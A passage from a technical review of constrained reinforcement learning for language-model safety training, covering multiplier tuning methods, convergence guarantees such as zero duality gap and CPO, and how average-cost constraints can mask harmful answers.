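| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4† | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6† |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7† | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9† | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7† |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1† | 4.4 / 25.4† | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6† |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429† | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
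| Walker | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8† |
| Walker | 400 | 4,334 / 410† | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418† |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8† | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506† | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

No method was best in all 16 cases. The fixed multiplier and PID control each exceeded the limit in seven cases, and the gradient rule did so in four. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven cases, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, the Goal task with a limit of 25, no method met the limit. The ranking could also change with the limit on the same task. On Push, only the gradient rule met the limit of 10, and only PID control met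 the limit of 25.

Some of these violations are too small to mean much. The gradient rule's average cost on Push was 25.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds, so the excess of 0.4 could easily be chance. An average within the limit can also hide violations. With the fixed multiplier on half-cheetah, the average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so at least one run must have gone over 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, to make violations less likely.

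The comparison between the two automatic methods depends heavily on their settings. PID control used a single configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and a derivative gain of zero. The gradient rule had a learning rate of 0.035, so by the printed formulas it responded to accumulated violations 350 times as fast. PID control did worst on Goal, where the cost was 27.5 under a limit of 10. If the multiplier λ changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run had 1,750 updates, and a steady violation of that size would have raised λ by only about 3 in total. The gradient rule would have raised it that much in five updates. PID control may have failed on Goal because its gains were too small, so the table is weak evidence against PID control in general.

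The fixed multiplier received much more tuning, 250 runs per task, although the same runs were used for both limits. But Spoor and colleagues chose it from smoothed curves, and they blame the smoothing for its cost of only 4.8 on Circle when the limit was 25. A developer who saw that result would lower the weight and train again, so the figures understate what further hand-tuning could achieve.

The study's clearest finding is that a good multiplier for one task or limit is often a poor one for another, even though the researchers rescaled the gradients so that a multiplier of 1 always gave reward and cost equal influence. The shape of the Pareto frontier also varied between tasks. On Circle, tightening the cost limit reduced the return sharply when the limit was below about 20, but very little when it was above that. On Hopper, the frontier was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and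 then steep again. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at two or three limits, such as 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

### From robots to language models

The advice to test several limits should carry over to language models because nothing in it depends on robots, but the ranking of the methods probably won't.

A simulator measures cost exactly, but a language model's harm score comes from a cost model that makes mistakes. The robots' costs add up over many steps, while a language model usually gets one score for a whole answer. Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, so a fixed weight should in theory be more predictable than it was for the robots.

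Automatic methods have less time to adjust the multiplier in shorter runs. The robot runs allowed well over a thousand multiplier updates, but Meta's runs for Llama 2 lasted only a few hundred steps. In a run that short, the multiplier's starting value and learning rate matter more. Each robot run took about 23 core-hours on ordinary processors, but few developers could afford to try 25 weights with ten seeds each on a large language model.

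### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Direct evidence from language models is limited. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models that write test attacks on other models, reports that a badly chosen learning rate made the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilised training. Dai and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate after the first round of Safe RLHF. This suggests that the first value did not suit the later rounds, although they also changed other settings.

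The way a method limits the multiplier can act like a change in learning rate. Moskovitz and colleagues limited theirs with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a multiplier of 0.96 moves only about 7% as fast as one near zero. When Dai, Chen and colleagues re-implemented the method with a language model as the reward model, this kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraints, so they replaced tanh with a plain cut-off at −1 and 1.

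*CSPO* adds a second penalty that applies only when the policy violates a constraint, which lets the multiplier adapt more slowly. The penalty is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost, which helps to prevent overshooting. However, the developer has to choose how strong the added penalty should be.

Some settings seem to need little tuning. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) tested upper bounds of 5, 10 and 20 on the multiplier in a version of primal-dual DPO. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores were identical to four decimal places, presumably because the multiplier never reached 5. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the step size was the same fraction of the multiplier's maximum in all five environments, so only the maximum had to change.

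Putting every cost on the same scale also helps. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one penalty weight and one threshold for six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving a car. Every task had a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The paper's method also corrected unsafe actions afterwards, so the penalty weight didn't have to be exactly right.

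*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* applies the same idea to GRPO, so a threshold of 0.01 lets at most 1% of answers break a rule. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward must add up to 1, so the multipliers need no separate upper bound. Since no violation can exceed 1, one learning rate could plausibly serve every constraint. However, the method counts slight and severe violations equally.

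### Automatic weights without thresholds

Other methods adjust the weights during training without a threshold, so they are an alternative to both hand-set weights and constraints. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two such methods and tests them mainly on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning.

The simpler method keeps the developer's weights and evaluates the policy after each step. If the new policy extends the Pareto frontier found so far, the method multiplies the next step's total reward by a larger number. This should have no effect under ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels any shared factor. Yet in one GRPO comparison, accuracy was 85.0% with the method and 83.2% without it, and average length was 619 tokens instead of 701. Unless the paper's version of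 GRPO skips the division, differences this large must be due to chance, which makes the paper's other small gains hard to trust.

The second method changes the weights themselves. At each step, it calculates the direction in which each reward would move the policy's parameters. A reward gains weight if its direction agrees with the sum of all the directions:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

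Here $J_i$ is the average of reward $i$, the angle brackets denote a dot product, and τ sets the speed of the change. With GRPO, the method reached 83.6% accuracy with an average length of 650 tokens. Three fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with averages of 831 to 861 tokens. All three gave short answers a weight between 0.25 and 0.375, so the test is weak evidence about fixed weights outside that range. The method gave limited gains on two models for which shorter answers were less accurate. Helpfulness and avoiding harm can conflict in the same way, and a developer most needs control over the trade-off when they do.

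He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAW* that this method lengthened each training step by 159% to 189% with two rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it also scored slightly below plain GRPO on a test of tool use, 35.6% against 36.3%. Their own method adds less than 3% to the training time. It weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean in the current batch, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from a reward that varies little relative to its mean. It beat GRPO on the same test by 1.0 percentage point with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.1 points with the 3-billion-parameter model.

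Dividing by the mean makes the result depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point again. A reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.5. Adding 4 points to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but cuts the ratio to 0.1. He et al. acknowledge this weakness for learned reward models, whose range is unknown. A developer who cares more about one reward than another still has to set a priority weight by hand.

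*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* instead lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is 0 when the average reward is at the bottom of its range and 1 when it is at the top. The developer sets the original weights $w_k$, the range of each reward and the exponent γ. The best exponent seems to depend on the set-up, since the researchers preferred 0.75 in one experiment and found 0.5 best in another.

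In the paper's comparison on maths problems, which used two or three seeds per setting, this method reached an average accuracy of 49.9%, against 47.4% for He and colleagues' method and 42.6% for GDPO. Answers were about 856 tokens long with the first two methods and 487 with GDPO, so GDPO traded more accuracy for brevity. At the end of training, the average rewards were 0.533 for correctness and 0.923 for length. If the original weights were equal, the formula gives length about a quarter of the weight of correctness. A fixed length weight of 0.25 might therefore have worked as well, but the comparison does not include one.

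These methods remove some of the search, but none lets the developer specify how much harm is acceptable. Under the last formula, a safety reward loses weight as the policy becomes safer and regains it if safety falls. Safety then settles wherever the formula balances it against helpfulness, whereas a multiplier responds to a threshold the developer chose. The paper notes that its method doesn't require the policy to preserve what it has already learned.

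### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give every approach the same starting model, prompts, reward models, KL penalty and total number of training runs. The total has to include runs used only to find a learning rate or a sensible threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues matched the number of preliminary runs, but they compared single settings instead of whole frontiers.

A fair comparison should also tune the weights by hand with a sensible search rather than a coarse grid. With one extra score, average harm should fall as the weight rises, so a developer can halve the remaining range on a log scale after each run. Six runs narrow a range from 0.1 to 10 down to a band about 7% wide, if noise doesn't mislead the search. With four extra scores the search is harder, because changing one weight affects all the scores. A comparison with only one constraint therefore tests constrained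 optimisation where it has the least advantage over hand-tuning.

Each approach should then produce a frontier, using several weights or several thresholds, with a few seeds for each. Human raters or scoring models not involved in training would judge all the policies, so that their helpfulness can be compared at the same level of harm. A final test would replace the cost model and count the runs each approach needs to return to the intended level of harm, because thresholds should save the most work there.

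No language-model study described so far meets all these conditions. Dai and colleagues' test of Safe RLHF leaves out the tuning count. The study of dynamic reward weighting plots frontiers, but it uses checkpoints saved during training and compares against only three fixed weightings. Agnihotri and colleagues also plot frontiers for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but each point is the average for a group of prompts, so the plots don't show what happens as the trade-off setting changes. Spoor and colleagues come closest, with ten seeds, a common evaluation and full frontiers for the fixed multipliers, but they tested the automatic methods at only two limits per task, with one configuration each.

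## What the convergence guarantees require

No experiment has settled whether constrained optimisation beats well-tuned weights, so its supporters also rely on mathematical guarantees. These cover separate claims: that a suitable multiplier exists, that a search can find it, that the final policy is good, and that each policy during training nearly meets the limit. Proving one does not prove the others, and each proof has its own conditions.

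### Zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, compare two numbers. One, $P^\star$, is the highest reward that a feasible policy can earn. The other, $D^\star$, is the lowest ceiling that any multiplier puts on that reward. They prove that the two are equal:

$$P^\star = D^\star = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-b)\big\}$$

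The theorem has three conditions. All scores must stay within a finite range. At least one policy must keep average harm strictly below the threshold (Slater's condition). There must be no restriction on how the policy randomises.

The proof relies on mixing policies, which also removes dents from the Pareto frontier. An equal mixture of the best policies for thresholds of 0 and 1 meets a threshold of 0.5, and its helpfulness is halfway between theirs. A graph of the highest achievable helpfulness at each threshold therefore has no dents. At any threshold that some policy can exceed, a straight line can touch the graph without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

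In tasks with many steps, two policies can lead to different situations, so Paternain and colleagues mix how often each policy takes each action in each situation. This can fail if the constraint must hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment. Training on single answers avoids this problem, but training an agent that uses tools over many steps might not.

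Slater's condition usually holds for one safety constraint, because a policy that always refuses should be well below the threshold. It can fail if the cost model scores refusals as harmful or if several constraints conflict. The amount of room also limits the size of the right multiplier. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has average harm $\xi$ below the threshold, then

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{V^\star - V(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

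where $V$ is helpfulness less the KL penalty and $V^\star$ is its best feasible value. In the earlier example with a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer, always refusing has $V=-1.10$ and leaves 1 point of room under a threshold of 0. The best feasible value is 0.758, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.86. Its actual value is 0.898. At a threshold of −0.9 only 0.1 points of room remain, and the limit rises to about 4.3. Developers can use such a bound to set a maximum for the multiplier that isn't too low.

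A zero duality gap doesn't guarantee that maximising the merged reward gives a feasible policy. Without a KL penalty, feasible and infeasible policies can both maximise the merged reward at the optimal multiplier, as in Szepesvári's example.

### The error from a limited network

A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues add an error term. They assume that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes close to it in every situation. "Close" means that the differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to at most ε. Writing $D_\theta^\star$ for the lowest ceiling when only network policies count, they prove

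$$P^\star - \big(B_r+\lambda_\varepsilon B_c\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\; D_\theta^\star \;\le\; P^\star$$

Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the cost, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the right multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later steps, and it is 0 when a whole answer counts as one action.

The error has two sources. The network can only approximate the best policy, which lowers the reward by up to $B_r\varepsilon$ when γ is 0. The approximation might also be slightly more harmful than the policy it approximates, so the proof starts from a policy that meets a threshold stricter by $B_c\varepsilon$. The multiplier measures the reward lost per unit of extra strictness.

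In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, the best feasible policy always gives the cautious answer and has a helpfulness of 1. Both $B_r$ and $B_c$ are 2. If ε is 0.1, the stricter threshold is −0.2, the multiplier at that threshold is 1, and the error is at most $(2+2)\times0.1=0.4$. The theorem then guarantees a value of at least 0.6.

For a real language model, ε is probably far larger. Paternain and colleagues note that many networks in the literature output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution, so they cannot represent most policies. A language model is more flexible because it gives a probability to every possible next token. However, it uses the same parameters for all prompts, and the condition covers every conceivable policy, including one that gives unrelated answers to similar prompts. A single badly approximated prompt can make ε large. ε reaches its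 maximum of 2 when policies have no answers in common, and the stricter threshold in the example would then be −4, which no policy can meet.

The bound is then uninformative, although the actual error may still be small. Useful policies tend to resemble the reference model, and a network may approximate such policies well. The optimality result for iterative dualisation has a similar limitation.

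### Training fully at every multiplier

A third theorem by Paternain and colleagues covers the search for the multiplier. At each round, the developer trains the policy until its merged reward is within δ of the best possible, measures the violation and adjusts λ with step size η. The search reaches its target after at most

$$K \le \frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^\star)^2}{2\eta\kappa}$$

rounds, where κ is the chosen accuracy. The ceiling at that point exceeds $P^\star$ by at most $\eta B/2+\delta+\kappa$, where $B$ depends on the range of the costs and the threshold.

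If λ starts at 0 and should be 1, with η and κ both at 0.1, the bound allows up to 50 rounds, each of which trains a policy almost to its optimum. In the three-answer example $B$ is 4, so the ceiling could still be too high by 0.3 + δ. The theorem limits only the error in the ceiling, not the harm of the last policy.

Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent must reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they found the best route exactly at each multiplier, the gap nearly disappeared. When they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, it shrank more slowly but still ended close to zero. When they made the policy coarser by forcing neighbouring squares to share an action, the gap grew, and with the coarsest policy the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

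Safe RLHF resembles the version with a single gradient step, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Methods that retrain the policy for each multiplier come closer to meeting its conditions, but nobody can check δ for a large network, because that would require knowing the best policy.

### Right on average, wrong every time

Many proofs for faster methods concern the average over all updates. Suppose a policy can either give a full answer, which scores one point for helpfulness and one for harm, or refuse, which scores zero for both. If average harm must be at most 0.5 and there is no KL penalty, the solution is to give full answers half the time, with a multiplier of 1.

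Let $p$ be the share of full answers. Each update first changes $p$ by $1-\lambda$, the net reward for a full answer, and then changes λ by the new violation, $p-0.5$. Starting from $p=0.8$ and $\lambda=1.1$, the values are:

| Update | Share of full answers | λ | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes, but too cautious |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes, but too cautious |
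| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes, but too cautious |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | No, and the cycle repeats |
| Average of updates 0 to 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |

The average over the six policies is exactly right, but three of them break the limit and the other three refuse too often. This run would count as a success under a theorem about averages, but a developer who released the last policy would get one that either breaks the limit or refuses too often.

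Li and colleagues show that if the policy and multiplier change at the same moment, each responding to the other's old value, the distance from the solution grows at every update in problems of this type. With a step size of 0.1 in this example, it grows by about 0.5% per update, or 64% over 100 updates. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. A KL penalty pulls the policy inwards, which is one reason real runs don't always oscillate.

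### Averaging parameters is different from averaging policies

The average policy in the table is a mixture that gives each answer its average probability across the six policies. Averaging the six networks' parameters would save the developer from storing and running all six, but it generally gives a different policy.

Consider a network with one parameter, θ. The log-odds of a full answer are θ on one prompt and 2θ on another.

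| | Full answers, prompt 1 | Full answers, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| θ = 4 | 98% | 99.97% |
| Average of the two policies | 74% | 75% |
| Average parameter, θ = 2 | 88% | 98% |

No other value of θ reproduces the average policy either. The policy gives full answers 74% of the time on the first prompt only when θ is about 1.05, and it then gives them 89% of the time on the second. This network therefore cannot represent the average policy.

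Deeper networks add another problem because they multiply parameters together. If the log-odds are $a\times b$, then $a=b=2$ and $a=b=-2$ give identical policies with log-odds of 4. Averaging the parameters gives $a=b=0$ and log-odds of 0. Averaging two networks that behave identically can therefore produce one that behaves differently. Developers sometimes merge models successfully, usually when both started from the same parameters, but theorems about average policies don't explain why this works.

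### Optimistic updates and the final policy

In February 2026, Li and colleagues proved a result about the final policy. Their optimistic primal-dual method keeps a policy and a multiplier, and also computes a forecast of each. One iteration has four steps:

1. Compute a forecast policy by improving the kept policy against the previous forecast multiplier.
2. Compute a forecast multiplier by adjusting the kept multiplier for the previous forecast policy's violation.
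3. Update the kept policy using the new forecast multiplier.
4. Update the kept multiplier using the new forecast policy's violation.

The policy and the multiplier can then respond to where the other is heading. A simpler version changes only the multiplier's update. Instead of adding the current violation $J_t$, it adds

$$2J_t - J_{t-1} = J_t + (J_t-J_{t-1})$$

When harm is falling, the term in brackets is negative, so the multiplier rises less or starts to fall before harm reaches the threshold. In the example above, the first update gives $p=0.7$ and $\lambda=1.1+2\times0.2-0.3=1.2$. The second gives $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, which is the solution, and neither value changes after that. It converges this quickly only because the step size is 1. Over a run, the bracketed terms add up to the latest violation minus the first, so the rule is nearly the same as a PID controller with equal proportional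 and integral gains and no derivative term.

For policies that can represent any distribution over answers, Li and colleagues prove that the kept policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big] + \|\lambda^\star-\hat\lambda_t\|^2 \;\le\; C_0\,\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

The error bound shrinks by the same factor, ρ, at each iteration. If ρ were 0.99, the bound would halve about every 69 iterations. The theorem requires Slater's condition, scores within a finite range, suitable step sizes and a KL penalty. The reference model must also give every possible answer a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. Each policy update must be exact, which would require the score of every possible answer to every prompt.

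The researchers illustrated the difference with a problem that had one prompt, two answers and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The constraint let the policy give the more helpful answer at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method reached the solution and ordinary updates did not. But if the policy and the multiplier are updated simultaneously, a calculation near the solution shows that ordinary updates spiral in towards it when the multiplier's step size is below $0.05/(0.3\times0.7)$, or about 0.24. The example shows that large steps can be unstable, but a developer might fix that by making them smaller.

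### From exact policies to networks

For a neural network, the theorem promises only that the final policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best network policy. The size of this neighbourhood depends on ε, which here means the error in each parameter update from limited samples and numerical approximation. One part of the extra error is proportional to

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

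This expression is tiny if ε is much smaller than $p_{\min}^2$, but whole answers have extremely low probabilities. A 20-token answer in which each token has probability one half has a probability of about one in a million. If that were the least likely answer, an update error of one in a million would make the expression about a million. Real answers are longer and the least likely ones have far lower probabilities, so the neighbourhood could include every policy.

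The proof also has a gap. It treats the set of network policies as convex, meaning that the network can represent a mixture of any two of them. Li and colleagues assume only that the set of allowed parameters is convex, which doesn't guarantee that the set of policies is. In the network with one parameter, θ can take any value on a line, but the network can't represent the mixture of two of its policies.

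Their experiment with a language model used the Safe RLHF project's first-round reward and cost models and about 27,000 training prompts. PPO trained the policy, and only the multiplier's update was optimistic. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The researchers chose aggressive settings to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version scored better than the ordinary method on helpfulness and safety, as measured by the reward and cost models. This suggests that it tolerates badly chosen learning rates better, but doesn't show an advantage at typical ones.

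### Convergence from human comparisons

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a different setting, in which a conversation is a series of steps that can continue indefinitely and later steps count for less. Their methods need no reward or cost model. People compare pairs of conversations for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also judge whether single conversations are harmless.

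After $T$ iterations, with $M$ people judging each item and conversations cut off after $H$ steps, the first method's average shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$1/\sqrt{T} \;+\; L\sqrt{(\log M)/M} \;+\; \gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$$

The three terms come from limited training, limited human feedback and the cut-off. The same expression bounds how far the average safety score can violate its constraint. Because this bound applies only to the average, early harmful policies and later overcautious ones can cancel out, as they do in the cycle above, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the final policy.

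Besides Slater's condition, the analysis assumes a known formula linking scores to human choices, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. The method inverts that formula to turn choice probabilities into score differences, and $L$ measures how much this can magnify errors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the magnification is 4 when two conversations score equally and about 150 when their scores differ by 5 points, so a few wrong votes can distort a large score difference.

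The policy must also be a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. At every iteration, the first method starts new conversations from every situation with every possible action. Liu and colleagues tested it with 10 situations, 4 actions and simulated judges. Even with 16 judges and one pair of conversations per entry, this setup needs 40 × 16 × 2 = 1,280 comparisons per iteration. For a language model, each possible conversation history would be a separate situation, so this procedure is impossible.

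Their second method avoids the full sweep by comparing the current policy with a randomly altered copy. Its guarantee is weaker because the training term shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations rather than 4 times as many, and the bound grows with the size of the table. In the experiment, this method converged much more slowly and did markedly worse with 16 judges than with more, whereas the first gained little from having more than 64. The researchers leave neural networks and tests on realistic language models to future work.

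### Constrained Policy Optimization

Primal-dual methods may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, since a robot can do damage while it learns. Their method, CPO, computes the multiplier from scratch at each update by solving a small constrained problem:

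$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[A_r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c]}{1-\gamma}\le b, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $J_c(\pi_k)$ is its cost, and $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages in reward and cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one. If the method solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

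$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any situation. The extra term arises because the method estimates the new policy's cost from situations that the old policy visited.

The bound can be very loose in long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\alpha_c=0.1$, it allows a violation of 140, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 if the cost per step is at most 1.

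When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, γ is 0 and the extra term disappears. The prompts come from a fixed set, so changing the policy doesn't change which prompts it receives. In theory, CPO would then satisfy the limit exactly at every update. If each token counts as an action and γ is close to 1, the bound is as loose as for the robot.

### From the bound to working code

Achiam and colleagues could not solve the update exactly, even for small networks. They used linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, then shortened the step until estimates from sampled data met the conditions. If no nearby policy met the limit, the method ignored reward for that update and only reduced cost. In most experiments, they also added the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin.

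These approximations matter for language models too. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 5 and a batch has 500 answers, the standard error of average harm is about 0.22, so a policy whose measured average is exactly at the limit could easily exceed it by that much. Most starting models would also exceed the limit, so training would begin with updates that don't take helpfulness into account.

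In simulated tasks where robots ran in circles or collected objects, CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected. In one primal-dual run, a four-legged robot stayed within the limit until it learned to run at around the 350th iteration, when its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. With a fixed penalty on the same task, the robot ignored the limit at a coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a coefficient of 5.

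Later results were less favourable to CPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Achiam co-wrote, reported that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO on a harder set of robot tasks, reversing the earlier result. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO missed the limit on all four tasks it compared, and attributed this to CPO's approximation errors. The Lagrangian methods also had problems, such as being needlessly cautious on one task and approaching the limit slowly on another. On planning problems from operations research, however, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that CPO and one Lagrangian method were among the methods that behaved most stably.

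Researchers still build on CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). But CPO's guarantee at every update is less useful for language models than for robots, because the final policy matters most for a language model.

### Guarantees and their conditions

The table applies each guarantee to a language model trained on whole answers.

| Guarantee | Main conditions | Do they hold in practice? |
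|---|---|---|
| Some multiplier closes the duality gap | A policy strictly below the threshold, scores in a finite range, free randomisation | The first two usually do. A network can't represent every random policy. |
| The gap stays small for a network | The network comes close to any policy on every prompt | Almost certainly not, though the actual gap may be small |
| The search for the multiplier converges | Near-optimal training at every multiplier | Not in Safe RLHF. Methods that retrain each time come closer, but nobody can verify it. |
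| Reward and safety are right on average (Liu and colleagues) | A policy stored as a table, human comparisons at every iteration | No |
| The final policy converges (Li and colleagues) | Exact updates over all possible answers | No |
| The final network policy ends up near the best one (Li and colleagues) | Update errors far smaller than the squared probability of the rarest answer, a convex set of policies | No |
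| Every update nearly meets the limit (Achiam and colleagues) | An exact solution to each local problem, accurate costs, a limit within reach of the current policy | Only approximately, because of sampling error and the straight-line approximations |

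## Harmful answers under a satisfied constraint

Even if training returns the most helpful policy that meets the safety constraint, the developer knows only one thing about its safety, that the cost model's average score on the training prompts is no higher than the threshold. The policy can still give harmful answers. Safe answers can offset them in the average, the sampled answers may not include them, the cost model can score them as safe, and users can send prompts unlike those in training.

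### Safe on average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal of Safe RLHF as a limit on every answer to every prompt:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0 \;\text{ for all } x \text{ and } y$$

They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant meant to control the probability of harmful answers. But limiting the average doesn't control that probability.

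Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless and the policy's answers to them have a cost of −2. The other 10% are dangerous, and the answers to those have a cost of 10. The average cost is

$$0.9\times(-2)+0.1\times 10=-0.8$$

The policy meets a threshold of 0 while giving a harmful answer to every dangerous prompt. The cost of those answers could rise to 18 before the constraint had any effect.

Constrained optimisation does not penalise harmful answers if the policy's average cost stays within the threshold. Suppose that on a dangerous prompt the harmful answer scores 3 for helpfulness, while a refusal scores 0 and has a cost of −5. Because the policy meets the threshold even with the harmful answers, the multiplier falls to zero and training rewards only helpfulness, which favours the harmful answer. Refusing would lower the average cost to −2.3, but the constrained objective does not reward that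 reduction.

A hand-set weight doesn't drop to zero when the average satisfies the constraint, so any weight above 0.2 would make the refusal score higher than the harmful answer here. But a weighted sum doesn't limit the harm on individual prompts either. If the harmful answer scored 9 for helpfulness, it would beat the refusal at a weight of 0.5.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this problem "safety compensation". In one experiment, the starting model had an average cost below the threshold although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training with a constraint on the average cost did not make it safer. A Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below a threshold of 0, but the cost model still rated 9.4% of its answers unsafe. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the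 average cost was −6.92 and 23.3% of answers were rated unsafe.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a constraint on the average harm score can allow harmful answers even when scores can't be negative, which stops safe answers from cancelling out harmful ones. With an average of 0.5, almost 12.5% of answers could score above 4. Negative scores remove this limit, so half the answers could score 20 if the other half scored −20.

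### Replacing the average

Several other limits would reject the policy in the example, but not all of them do so at every setting.

| Limit | Value for the example policy | Does it meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Average cost on dangerous prompts at most 0 | 10 | No |
| Average cost at most 0, with negative costs counted as 0 | 1 | No |
| At most 5% of answers with a cost above 0 | 10% | No |
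| At most 10% of answers with a cost above 0 | 10% | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of answers at most 0 | 10 | No |
| Average cost of the worst 60% of answers at most 0 | 0 | Yes |

The simplest change is a separate constraint for dangerous prompts. It needs no new algorithm, only a second multiplier and a way to tell which prompts are dangerous. If a dangerous prompt is tagged as harmless, its score is averaged with those of the harmless prompts, which again masks a harmful answer. Averaging can also mask harmful answers within the dangerous group if very cautious answers about weapons offset harmful ones about fraud.

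Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method in the paper on safety compensation, replaces each cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$ before averaging. A safe answer then counts as zero, so it can't offset a harmful one, however safe it is. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty takes the average first, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. In each batch, RePO uses safe answers to train the model for helpfulness only and applies the harm penalty only to unsafe ones.

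This also removes a reason to refuse. The earlier example had a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer. The refusal scores better than the cautious answer under the ordinary cost because it is safer, even though both are within the limit. The next table compares the best policies that give the full answer 5% of the time.

| Cost used | Multiplier | Refusal | Cautious | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
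| Ordinary cost | 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Violations only | 1.8 | 26% | 69% | 5% |

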